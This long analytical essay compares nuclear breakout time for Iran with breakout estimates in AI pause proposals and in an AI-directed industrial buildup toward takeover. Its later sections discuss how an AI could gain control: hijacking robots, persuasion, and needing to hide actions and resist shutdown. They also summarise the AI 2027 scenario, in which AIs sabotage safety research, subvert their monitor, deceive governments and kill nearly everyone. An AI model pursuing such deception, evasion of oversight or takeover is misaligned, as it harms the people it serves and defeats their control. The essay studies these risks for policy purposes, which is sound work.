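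At the IAEA board's November meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that Grossi told the board the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr. The four governments cited his view that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning to the bombed sites. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported that the agency has asked Iran to consider "incremental steps". Concern has spread to places the agency never monitored. In September, Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) described new alarm about Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near Natanz that Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike.

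Iran's parliament has been discussing withdrawal from the NPT. Lawmakers submitted a bill in September, according to *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. Later that month, a deputy speaker said parliament would consider a withdrawal proposal, according to Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026). In mid-November, Iran was still a party to the treaty, and Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) still described withdrawal as something a senior member of parliament wanted.

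Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, said in September that Iran would not withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, on instructions from higher officials, according to an Arabic report by the Egyptian news site Vetogate (2026). He added that the time to leave would be when Iran had a nuclear weapon, and that even debating withdrawal could further harm the country. He is one lawmaker, and he may have mainly wanted to quieten his colleagues. But if the government followed his advice, the treaty's ninety-day notice would be useless as a warning, because Iran would already have a weapon when it gave notice.

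Another attack is possible. In early December, International Business Times' *Netanyahu Reportedly Sought to Resume Strikes Against Iran This Week* (2026) reported that Netanyahu had proposed that Israel strike alone, with American help defending against retaliation, and that Washington had resisted. On 4 December, CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that Trump thought it would "make sense" for Israel to resume strikes once it had formed a new government. He also argued that the blockade had made American military action unnecessary.

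### Did the measure help?

Supporters of breakout time can point to the limits that negotiators designed around a one-year target, which held for about three and a half years while Iran kept to the deal. After July 2019, successive estimates showed the margin shrinking, and governments had more than two years of warning before it fell to weeks. They used some of that time for sanctions and some for talks on restoring the deal, but neither worked. The measure did well at tracking what Iran could do at its declared plants until about 2022.

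Critics of the measure think it directed attention to the wrong things and turned a capability into a reason for war. The second claim is plausible. If breakout time is a week and an effective response takes longer, a government that refuses to let Iran have enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb cannot wait until Iran starts producing it. The government has to act on the capability, whatever it believes about Iran's intent.

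The record only partly supports this argument. Three years of very short estimates did not lead to an attack on the enrichment plants, and the larger war began when the official estimate was nine months to a year. In 2025, Israel also claimed to have evidence of intent. Even without the measure, governments would still have worried about a hostile state with hundreds of kilograms of nearly weapons-grade uranium. The published figures made it easy to express that worry in one sentence, often without defining breakout time.

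The criticism about secret sites is stronger. The 2015 deal addressed the risk of such sites by providing for monitoring of centrifuge production for twenty years and of uranium mining and milling for twenty-five. But when Iran ended that monitoring in 2021, the published breakout time did not change, because the loss of monitoring did not change the number of centrifuges or the amount of uranium in the calculation. Iran also began enriching to 60 per cent that year, which shortened the estimate and got far more attention. Five years later, the known plants are in ruins, and the centrifuges that matter most are those Iran may have made after the monitoring ended.

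Because other governments watched Iran's breakout time, Iran could also put pressure on them by shortening it. Enriching uranium to 60 per cent had little civilian use, but it was quick, visible and reversible, and it reminded other governments what Iran could do if talks failed. This gave Iran some bargaining power but did not deter an attack. Levite and Dalton suggest that some states, Iran among them, may conclude from the 2026 war that being close to a bomb is not enough and that they need the weapon itself. A state that drew that lesson would have a strong reason to hide any new centrifuges, and breakout estimates would then leave them out.

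## Breakout time in proposals to pause AI development

Some proposals for an international pause in AI development use breakout time, or a similar measure, to decide where to set limits. They estimate how long it would take to develop a more capable AI model, not how long it would take to build weapons, robots or factories. Even a perfect estimate would therefore cover only the work done in data centres, which is one part of reaching a decisive physical capability.

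Under a pause, developers would agree not to train models beyond a certain level. The worry, much as with Iran, is that a country might respect the limit for years and then cross it quickly or secretly, before others have time to notice and respond.

### A limit chosen for the time it leaves

Of the proposals to pause AI development, one published online in September 2026 follows the 2015 Iran deal most closely. It would set the permitted level of AI according to how much time other parties need to respond, whereas other plans would freeze AI at its current level, ban particular dangerous abilities or cap the number of chips. The level would be low enough that a skilled, well-funded team that broke the rules would take two to three years to produce a dangerous model, meaning one that can improve itself without human researchers or help somebody carry out a biological attack.

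The author wants one year of actual breakout time, which should let slow institutions react, but doubles or triples that figure because AI progress is so hard to estimate. If breakout time were estimated at three years but was actually one, there would still be enough time. The same proportional error in a one-year estimate would leave only four months. The author admits that one year is somewhat arbitrary, but the margin is sensible. The one-year target in the Iran deal left much less room for error.

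A permitted level of capability that is harmless in itself could still be too close to a dangerous one, because AI models already help researchers build their successors. A team that starts 80 per cent of the way to a dangerous model would probably cover the last 20 per cent faster than the previous 20 per cent. Breakout time also depends on the number of chips, so negotiators could trade the limit on capability against the limit on chips, much as they could with centrifuges and enriched uranium. A pause that permitted a stronger model might give the same breakout time as one that permitted a weaker model and twice as many chips. If somebody leaked a better training method, the authority overseeing the pause would lower the permitted level of capability.

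The two-year target would be hard to meet. In September the author thought AI was one to two years from improving itself without people, so companies would have to delete some of their best models. But the best models that anyone could download were only six to eight months behind the companies' best, and nobody can recall those. By these estimates, going back to the level of the downloadable models would give a breakout time of 18 to 32 months. That meets the target only if the more optimistic estimates are right. Otherwise, taking chips out of use would have to make up the difference.

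### Chips, models and uranium

The proposal treats advanced chips as the counterpart of enriched uranium. Both are expensive, hard to make and necessary for the dangerous product. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few companies the chip supply depends on. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The paper concludes that an agreement could track new chips from the factory onwards.

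Baker (2023) had already made the nuclear comparison in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. He argued that, with some preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI treaty through hardware would be ones that nuclear arms control had managed. One such difficulty is that governments may not want to reveal where their data centres are.

In a breakout calculation, though, chips are more like centrifuges than uranium, because they determine how fast the work goes. A trained model is closer to a stock of enriched uranium, because it stores work already done. The September proposal contrasts AI with uranium, where each pound takes the same effort. This contrast is slightly overstated, since the early stages of enrichment take most of the work. But uranium enriched to 60 per cent does not make the centrifuges spin faster, whereas a capable model can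 speed up the research that leads to the next one.

Two other differences make AI harder to control. A government can ship uranium abroad and let inspectors weigh what is left, but if it deletes a model, it cannot easily prove that it kept no copy. AI also has no lasting equivalent of the significant quantity, because the computation needed to train a model of a given ability shrinks over time, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that this computation has fallen by about a factor of three each year.

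### How long a rival needs to catch up

The most detailed calculation is in *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026). In its scenario, two countries stop developing more capable models while one is ahead, and the follower then resumes in secret. The follower's catch-up time is how long it needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped.

In Gan's main example the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up. At first, 81 per cent of its progress comes from learning the leader's methods, which Gan calls diffusion. Each month it closes about a tenth of the remaining gap this way, so diffusion contributes less and less as the gap shrinks, and the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own, slower research. In a simplified version where that research has a constant speed, the catch-up time is

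T = (1/δ) · ln(1 + δG/a)

G is the gap when the leader stops, δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and a is the speed of the follower's own research. If diffusion supplies 80 per cent of the follower's progress when the leader stops, δG/a equals 4 and the catch-up time is about twice the original lead.

The leader keeps its lead if it discovers the violation and restarts its own programme in time:

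D + L < T

where D is the detection delay and L is the restart delay. (It also keeps its lead if the pause was due to end before the follower caught up.) This is the warning inequality with catch-up time in place of breakout time. It has no term for confirmation, because Gan assumes that every finding is public and true. The response window is T − L, the longest delay in detecting a violation that still leaves time for a response to work. Gan's main example sets the restart delay to zero, so the response window equals the catch-up time.

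In this model, the leader responds to a violation by resuming the race, not by stopping the violator. The American consultants of 1946 similarly expected other nations to arm themselves if one seized the atomic plants on its territory. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think this could make an agreement based on verification fairly stable. Either side could abandon it suddenly, but the other could do the same once it noticed, so the first would find it hard to build a large lead.

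The catch-up time falls below 12 months as the pause continues. Both countries keep installing chips for permitted uses, and Gan assumes that their total computing power doubles every six months. Extra computing power brings diminishing returns, so research capacity doubles only every year. A follower that waits before cheating still has more chips with which to close the same gap.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time | Average time to detection needed to deter |
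|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 31 months |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 27 months |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 22 months |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 19 months |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 15 months |

A fixed time limit for detecting violations therefore stops working. Suppose inspectors commit to detecting any violation within a year, which is just fast enough at the start. If the follower begins cheating in month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the limit, but the follower passed the leader more than a month before they found out.

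### Deterrence with a one-in-three chance of detection

The last column of the table looks far too lenient, since the average time to detection is much longer than the catch-up time. It follows from the scores that Gan gives to the possible outcomes. Each country gets 2.5 if both respect the pause. A country gets 3.2 if it cheats and nobody finds out in time, and 1.0 if the other side does find out and both go back to racing. If q is the probability of timely detection, cheating is worth on average

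3.2 · (1 − q) + 1.0 · q = 3.2 − 2.2q

This equals 2.5 when q is 32 per cent. A government that weighs the odds then has nothing to gain by cheating, although an attempt would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Ticket inspectors can likewise deter fare-dodging without checking most passengers.

A government may still cheat if it misjudges the odds or wants the lead more than Gan assumes, and it will probably succeed. Raising the value of successful cheating from 3.2 to 4 raises the probability of detection needed to deter it to 50 per cent. If the leader wanted to hold the chance of successful cheating at the start of the pause to 10 per cent, monitoring would have to uncover a violation after about five months on average, instead of 31.

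Monitoring also costs money, and neither country will spend more on it than it gains from the pause. In the main example, the best monitoring they will pay for takes 18 months on average to uncover a violation. This deters cheating only while the response window is at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The catch-up time falls below that at month 18.9. From then on, enough monitoring to deter the follower would cost more than the pause is worth to either country. Even at the start, when monitoring works best, a secret programme would have about an even chance of success against the best monitoring the two countries would pay for.

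### What the dates depend on

The catch-up time falls because compute grows, whatever scores Gan chooses, but the date of month 18.9 is much less certain. Gan says there is no evidence for choosing the values of survival and control, and takes the six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time from forecasters' judgements. The next table shows how much the date moves when one assumption changes.

| Assumption changed | Last month in which the pause is supportable |
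|---|---|
| None (main example) | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

In the last row the follower is still six months behind and learns nothing from the leader, but it catches up in 4.4 months through its own research. Halving the cost of monitoring would reduce the critical window to 3.45 months, so the pause could at least begin.

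The leader's threat to restart also has to be believable. In the forecasters' scenario, a race that begins at the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. At those odds, the leader would rather stay paused and lose its lead than restart, so no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. Racing becomes safe enough for the threat to work only after about six months of safety research. With those numbers, the agreement holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

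A follower that overtakes a paused leader may not stay ahead. If it cheats from the beginning and the leader waits out the full 36-month pause, the follower passes the leader's frozen level, but the leader is still the first to develop AI that is better than human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. This is because the follower has nobody to learn from once it is ahead, and its own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's speed. Gan accepts that this breakout would not be decisive if "decisive" meant reaching that capability first. The response window matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. Breakout times that stop at the material for a bomb have a similar problem, because reaching the measured point may not give anyone a usable advantage.

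Between countries of equal ability there is no gap to close, and any secret progress puts the cheater ahead. Gan instead measures how long a cheater would need to build up a decisive lead. If that lead is the progress a full-speed programme would have made in the first 12 months without a pause, Gan's formula for the window after d months simplifies to

W = 12 · log₂(1 + 2^(−d/12)) months

The window is 12 months at the start, 7 months after one year and 3.9 months after two years. After five years it would be about 16 days.

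A shrinking window also affects how much notice countries should have to give before openly leaving an agreement. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines a state outside the agreement that gets enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre for them. Members must be able to withdraw and resume development in time to stay ahead. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so Finke recommends a four-month notice period, slightly longer than the NPT's ninety days. If construction gets faster, as Finke thinks it could, the same notice period would keep members' development paused while the outsider caught up.

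### Limits on hidden chips

Gan's follower can use its growing compute for a secret programme until someone discovers it. Two other plans would make this much harder by putting nearly all chips under inspection, so a country that wanted to cheat secretly would have to use chips the inspectors had missed. In the terms used for Iran, these plans are meant to rule out an undetected dash, leaving only sneak-out.

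Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the first of these plans, a draft agreement from November 2025. MIRI is an American nonprofit that wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task, until it is safe. The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It also bans keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. The H100 is a common Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

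The draft's limits deal mainly with secret violations. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the concern that leaving existing chips in place makes breakout time "too short", because a country that openly defied the agreement could quickly use them. If governments dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. The draft keeps the chips so people can keep using today's AI, and relies on inspection and enforcement.

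*AI 2040*, by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project whose figures Gan borrows, recommends the other plan, Plan A, in the form of a story. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to inspect each other's data centres. They let AI advance under a shared limit, pause in 2035 when it is about as capable as the best human experts, and restart in 2040. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of *AI 2040*, summarises the estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips and that a secret programme using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

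The difference in compute can explain most of the gap between Plan A's estimate of a decade and Gan's 12 months. Under Gan's assumption about diminishing returns, a programme with 1.5 per cent of the research compute works at about 12 per cent of the speed. If it got no new chips and learned nothing from others, it would need about 12 years to make the progress that a full programme with growing compute would make in its first 12 months. Plan A's estimate is therefore reasonable for sneak-out if the hidden share is that small.

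A dash, in which a country seizes its own data centres to resume AI development, is much more worrying. The inspected chips still work, and under Plan A their number keeps growing. Both countries would also have access to the same models, so they would be close to equals. If compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, a country that seized its data centres at the end of the five-year pause could make a year's worth of progress in roughly 16 days. This figure is rough because Plan A would pause development at a higher level of ability than in Gan's example. Inspectors would probably notice the seizure immediately, but the other government would have only about two weeks to decide what to do.

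### Finding what is left

Koopmanschap and Barten examined whether inspectors could enforce limits like these as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls. They expect control of declared chips and new chips to remain feasible, but they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Researchers using public sources can usually find a data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 megawatts, if nobody is trying to hide it. Detection quickly becomes unreliable below that size because the sites look more like ordinary buildings. If the owner is hiding the site, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone can fully rule out even a site with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The 10,000 figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

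A site of 10,000 chips has more than 600 times as many as MIRI's limit of 16. The table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to complete a banned training run. The times are based on the assumption that each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its nominal speed. The 10²⁷ column uses the highest threshold for a ban among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare.

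| H100-equivalents at the site | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 10 months |

The 16-chip limit fits the ban at 10²⁴ operations well, since a site of that size would need about five years to perform that many. Inspectors could not count on finding a site of 1,000 chips before it finished a banned run, but a run of 10²⁴ operations would not produce a dangerous model today. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, each took four or five times as many. Like the significant quantity, MIRI's 10²⁴ limit includes a safety margin, so a violator would have to exceed it by a lot to do serious harm.

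Better training methods would use up that margin. If they kept improving threefold each year, then after two years a developer could match the result of a 10²⁷-operation run with about 10²⁶ operations. A site of 10,000 H100s would finish in under eleven months instead of eight years. This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips. Sudden advances especially worry them. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another invention like that could shorten every breakout estimate with little warning.

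Plan A depends less on finding every small site, because it allows for some hidden chips from the start. Its weak point is the estimate of how many chips would be hidden. Researchers have counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, and the owners of 15.7 million can be identified from public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the others but would still leave around a million, or 5 per cent of the total, unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, about a third of the country's computing power, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. American records may not show where smuggled chips are, though the Chinese government may know.

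Governments with access to manufacturers' sales records should be able to track compute better than outside researchers, but the breakout time is sensitive to how much better. If a secret programme had 5 per cent of the compute instead of 1.5, the 12 years calculated above would fall to about six and a half. Plan A lasts eleven years from the first agreement to the restart, so the programme could finish well before the end.

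Inspectors would at least have those six and a half years to find it, far longer than in any of Gan's examples. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that do not depend on the size of a building, such as protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could start on these with relatively little preparation, although nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal team. Monitoring devices in or attached to the chips could give firmer evidence about declared sites, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around them until engineers have developed and tested them much further.

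## Whether an AI-directed buildup has a definable start and end

To overpower everyone else, an AI-directed actor would need more than capable models. It would also need physical means, such as machines and weapons, or people willing to do what it wants. It is tempting to estimate how long it would take to get them as analysts do for uranium: work out how much the actor needs, subtract what it has, and divide by how fast it can make more. That calculation gives useful warning only if five premises hold:

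1. There is a known end point, an amount at which the capability exists.
2. Every route to that point passes through a scarce input.
3. Outsiders know how much of the input the actor has at the start.
4. Something bounds the rate at which the actor can produce more.
5. Outsiders can see the attempt soon after it begins.

If E is the amount needed, S the starting stock and r the highest rate of production, breakout time is

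B = (E − S) / r

Without a known end point, the formula has no value for E. Counting a single input is enough only when that input is scarce and every route requires it. If some route avoids it, the actor can finish before B has run out, and the estimate is no longer a lower bound, which was the best reason for using it in Iran's case. When the attempt is detected does not change B, but it determines how much of B is left as warning.

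Uranium under safeguards meets these premises fairly well, and Iran's case shows which of them are fragile.

| Premise | Iran before June 2025 | Iran in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known end point | Yes, by convention: 25 kg of U-235 | Unchanged |
| Scarce input on every route | Yes: highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Unchanged |
| Known starting stock | Yes, for declared uranium | No |
| Bounded production | Yes at declared plants, but nobody had counted the centrifuges made since 2021 | Nobody outside Iran knows how many centrifuges work |
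| Attempt soon visible | Probably at declared plants, not at secret ones | Only through intelligence or satellites |

The premises about the end point and the scarce input still held after the bombing because they come mostly from physics. A bomb needs enough fissile material with or without inspections. The other premises depended on inspectors and failed when the inspectors left. In an AI-directed buildup, inspectors could count robots and factories if governments let them in, but they could not work out from physics how many robots would be decisive.

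### An industry that runs without people

The most carefully defined candidate for an end point is self-sufficient AI, a term from Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It means AI that, together with mines, factories, chip plants and robots, can keep increasing its own population without human labour, mental or physical. If a plague killed everybody, such AI systems could still repair their machines, keep the power stations running, mine quartz, turn it into silicon and etch it into new chips.

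In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI might stop needing humans. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, with a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

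Both forecasts start from today and follow ordinary commercial development, so neither is a breakout time. They are more like a forecast of when a country will have a centrifuge industry than an estimate of how fast it could then make a bomb. But commercial development can shorten a later breakout. A state that already has low-enriched uranium has less enrichment left to do before it can make a bomb. Similarly, the more companies automate for profit, in chip plants for example, the less an AI would have left to do if it decided to manage without people.

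Some of Lee's doubts are about speed, but others make it hard to decide what to count. He thinks today's humanoid robots fall far short of the human hand in touch and fine control, and that they wear out too quickly. If a robot's elbow motor fails after a week, it would take about 520 such robots, one after another, to match a single robot that lasted ten years, so the number built means little without a figure for how long they last. Lee also points out that quality, numbers and cost can partly substitute for one another. Cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most jobs if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. Uranium is much easier to count because one kilogram of U-235 is as good as another.

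A buildup may also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of workers know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong without them. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on much of this knowledge, because automating the work would be profitable. If they haven't, she says, AI may become good enough at learning to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. If she is right about learning, a smarter AI could get by with less equipment and preparation. The amount needed to complete the buildup would then drop whenever the AI improved, and an inspector counting machines would not see the change.

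### Counting the people who are still needed

Cotra herself calls full self-sufficiency a late milestone and expects weaker milestones to matter more for policy. She would like to know how many people a given population of AIs still depends on. She guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions, and Lee does not dispute this. She thinks that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could keep the AIs running.

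Lee thinks an AI could in principle run a whole society a decade or more before robots could replace everyone, by directing people through cameras and earpieces, if they would put up with it. But he expects that it would need tens of millions of people. A robot may do 99 per cent of a job in a Chilean mine, he argues, but somebody has to be there for the other 1 per cent, and the same is true of work on telephone poles, in crawl spaces and in forests all over the world. Cotra thinks robots could do enough of this work that the AI would need only thousands of people alongside millions of robots.

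The number of people the AIs need is the closest thing in their debate to a significant quantity, because it is a single number that researchers could estimate. They would have to map every step from the mine to the data centre, which Cotra wants somebody to do. She says it matters a great deal whether the AIs need a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000, but she does not say which figure should trigger a warning. Governments could agree on a threshold by convention, as the IAEA did with 25 kilograms. However, the IAEA could draw on experience of building real bombs, and nobody has comparable experience of AI running an industry alone.

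### A few computers and a few robots

Some people who write about AI risk put the end point far lower. In one thought experiment, all humans die at once and leave behind an AI as able as a great scientist. It runs on one chip with its own solar panel and operates two robots remotely. The robots collect more chips and panels from empty houses, and each new chip runs another copy of the AI. Rebuilding a chip industry might take a very long time, but with no humans left, the AI would have no deadline.

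An AI with its own solar panel could keep running even if electricity grids failed within days or weeks without people to run them. At least one sceptic accepted that such an AI could rebuild supply chains, though slowly and painfully. The disagreement is then over how much hardware the AI needs. If it needs a data centre of 10,000 advanced chips, two robots would not be enough. The data centre would draw about 10 megawatts, which would take about 125,000 solar panels at an average of 80 watts each, plus batteries for the night. If one chip is enough, the end point is so low that no inspector could notice an actor approaching it.

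This scenario also assumes that the humans are already gone. Its few machines are enough to survive a catastrophe, but something else has to cause it first.

### How much industry a takeover needs

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that often works on national security, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he and his colleagues began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They tested it against nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate, asking whether AI could cause extinction by these means, not whether it would try.

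They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, because people are too numerous and too widely scattered. They could not rule out pathogens. They concluded that powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, although the report admits that AI's part in this was unclear, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). In every case, Vermeer writes, an AI would need four things:

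- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to carry on without people to maintain it.

The last of these is close to Cotra's self-sufficiency, and for the same reason. An AI that killed the people who ran its power stations would soon stop working, probably before it had reached the last isolated communities.

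The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, thinks RAND should have used AI control rather than human extinction as the end point. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), argues that conquerors seldom kill everyone, and instead show enough strength to make resistance pointless. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after Germany bombed Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the country's 9 million inhabitants. Once an AI had control, it could take as long as it liked to do anything else it wanted, including causing human extinction.

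The reply is right about the order of events. People could lose the ability to stop the AI years before it becomes self-sufficient, and the earlier moment is the one that matters for warning. The Dutch example is weaker evidence about how much industry a takeover needs. Few deaths may be enough for a conquest, but the German attack relied on a bomber fleet, an army already fighting inside the country, and the extensive industry that had equipped both.

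The Observatory also argues, without relying on Rotterdam, that an AI might gain control with hardly any machines of its own by manipulating beliefs through the media, or by stealing money and hiring people. The Observatory rightly concedes that this is speculative and that calculation can do little to prove or disprove it. This is a problem for breakout time, because if persuasion is enough, there is no quantity to calculate it from.

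Current assessments of AI have the same feature. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. According to Axios, AI would first have to become far better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions from its supervisors, stopping them from switching it off, and gaining access to systems that act on the physical world. Only the last of these has much to do with physical means, and somebody else could have built the machines involved.

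The force needed to defeat the world's armies depends on the opponents, whereas a significant quantity of uranium stays the same whatever a country's neighbours do. Such a force would seem to be a more straightforward end point because people can count weapons, but the force required grows if the opponents arm, and may be very small if they let the same AI run their drones and missile defences.

| Candidate end point | What to count | Main difficulty |
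|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficient industry | People the AI still needs | People may have lost control long before |
| Force able to defeat armies | Weapons on both sides | Depends on who controls the defenders' weapons |
| A few computers kept running | Chips, power supplies and robots | Depends on how little hardware the AI needs |
| Control through persuasion | Nothing physical | No quantity to measure |

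These candidates range from two robots to the millions that Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need. At a fixed rate of production, the longest breakout time would be more than a million times the shortest. For Iran, the disagreement about how much uranium a bomb needs changed the estimate by less than a third.

### Scarce inputs and borrowed machines

Even with an agreed end point, analysts would need a scarce input to count as a measure of progress towards it. Advanced chips are an obvious choice because few companies can make them. But chips directly limit how much an AI can think, and only indirectly how much it can build. Millions are also already in use, so an actor that took over existing data centres would not need to make more for some time.

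In Cotra's account, the scarce input before AI becomes self-sufficient is human labour. If an AI depends on ten million people, they could refuse to work for it, which would be a very effective safeguard if they knew what they were working for. If they didn't know, the AI would only need to offer good wages. Some possible routes to a decisive capability use little industry or labour, such as taking over existing weapons or releasing a pathogen. Cotra also thinks that tiny machines inspired by biology might make AI self-sufficient before humanoid robots do. A count of robots and factories would miss all of these, so it could not give a lower bound on breakout time.

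The starting stock is also uncertain. Inspectors could find out how many robots a company or government owned, but an AI might not be limited to its owner's machines. In a paper on robotics and advanced AI, RAND warns that millions of robots could one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. It expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and thinks existing security practices could reduce those risks if applied properly. In a scenario from RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence, an AI controls robots, drones and the systems that run critical infrastructure.

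An actor could take over other people's robots by breaking into computers, but Iran could not add Germany's enriched uranium to its own that way. For robots, the starting stock S therefore has to include everything the actor could take over as well as everything it owns. Suppose the end point is a million robots, and an actor owns 10,000 and makes 10,000 a month. The formula gives 99 months, but if the actor can take over another 990,000 in one night, it needs only one night. The security of other people's robots would then matter far more than how fast the actor could build its own.

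### A buildup that everybody approved

The start of a buildup should be easier to find than its end, because somebody has to build the first factory. But finding the start may not help if the whole buildup is public and legal. *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes such a buildup in the ending where the race between the United States and China continues.

By September 2027 in the story, an American company's AI, Agent-4, has its own aims and is planning to build a successor, Agent-5, that shares them. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most of the government. In 2028 it persuades the American military that China is developing terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AIs make the same argument about America in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones in which AI plans the factories and officials waive the usual rules. Investors put in trillions of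 dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI come to do the building for huge salaries. Some factories make weapons or consumer goods, but most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity.

In 2029 the two countries agree to stop the arms race and replace their AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1. Neither country knows that the AIs have designed it to serve the AIs' own interests. The zones spread around the world with the permission of local residents, and in mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone.

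Satellites could photograph these factories and inspectors could tour them, but the intention behind them, and only that, is secret. Measuring a breakout time requires first deciding when the attempt began and when it succeeded, and the story allows several reasonable answers.

| Start of the attempt | Time until humans would plainly lose a fight (late 2029) | Time until the attack (mid-2030) |
|---|---|---|
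| Agent-4 plans a successor loyal to itself, September 2027 | Just over 2 years | Almost 3 years |
| The factory zones open, about mid-2028 | About 17 months | 2 years |
| Consensus-1 expands into areas where people live, early 2030 | Already past | A few months |

None of these intervals would help much, because the last month in which people have any plausible chance of keeping control is December 2027. The zones open about six months later, so even a report made on the day the first factory was finished would come too late. About 17 months pass between mid-2028 and late 2029, which is more warning than the 2015 deal promised for Iran. But to be useful, warning must also last longer than the response takes. By mid-2028 Agent-5 has subverted the system that monitors it and advises the officials who would have to order a response, so they would be unable to use the warning however long it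 was.

The people in the story do get an earlier sign. In September 2027, monitors find that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when they add random noise to its workings, as though it had been sabotaging the work. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it is thinking about deception and takeover. But the probes are known to raise false alarms, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Somebody leaks a memo to the press in October, and an oversight committee then votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4. Detection therefore comes about nine months before the first factory, though the suspicion is never confirmed.

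A threshold state that follows the rules poses a milder form of this problem. It also builds lawful capacity openly while outsiders argue about its intentions, but it must still take some recognisable steps before it has a bomb, such as enriching to weapons grade or removing material from safeguards. Other governments can agree in advance to treat those steps as a warning. The factories in *AI 2027* take no such step until the attack. Governments could create one, for example by requiring separate approval before AI-run factories make equipment for more factories, but in the story they would have given that approval.

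Israel and the United States distrusted Iran and watched its nuclear program from outside. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the governments that ought to be suspicious are the AI's customers, and they want more factories because they fear each other. A buildup run by an AI that did serve its users would look the same to these governments, so treating every large buildup as an attack would mean giving up the benefits of the legitimate ones.

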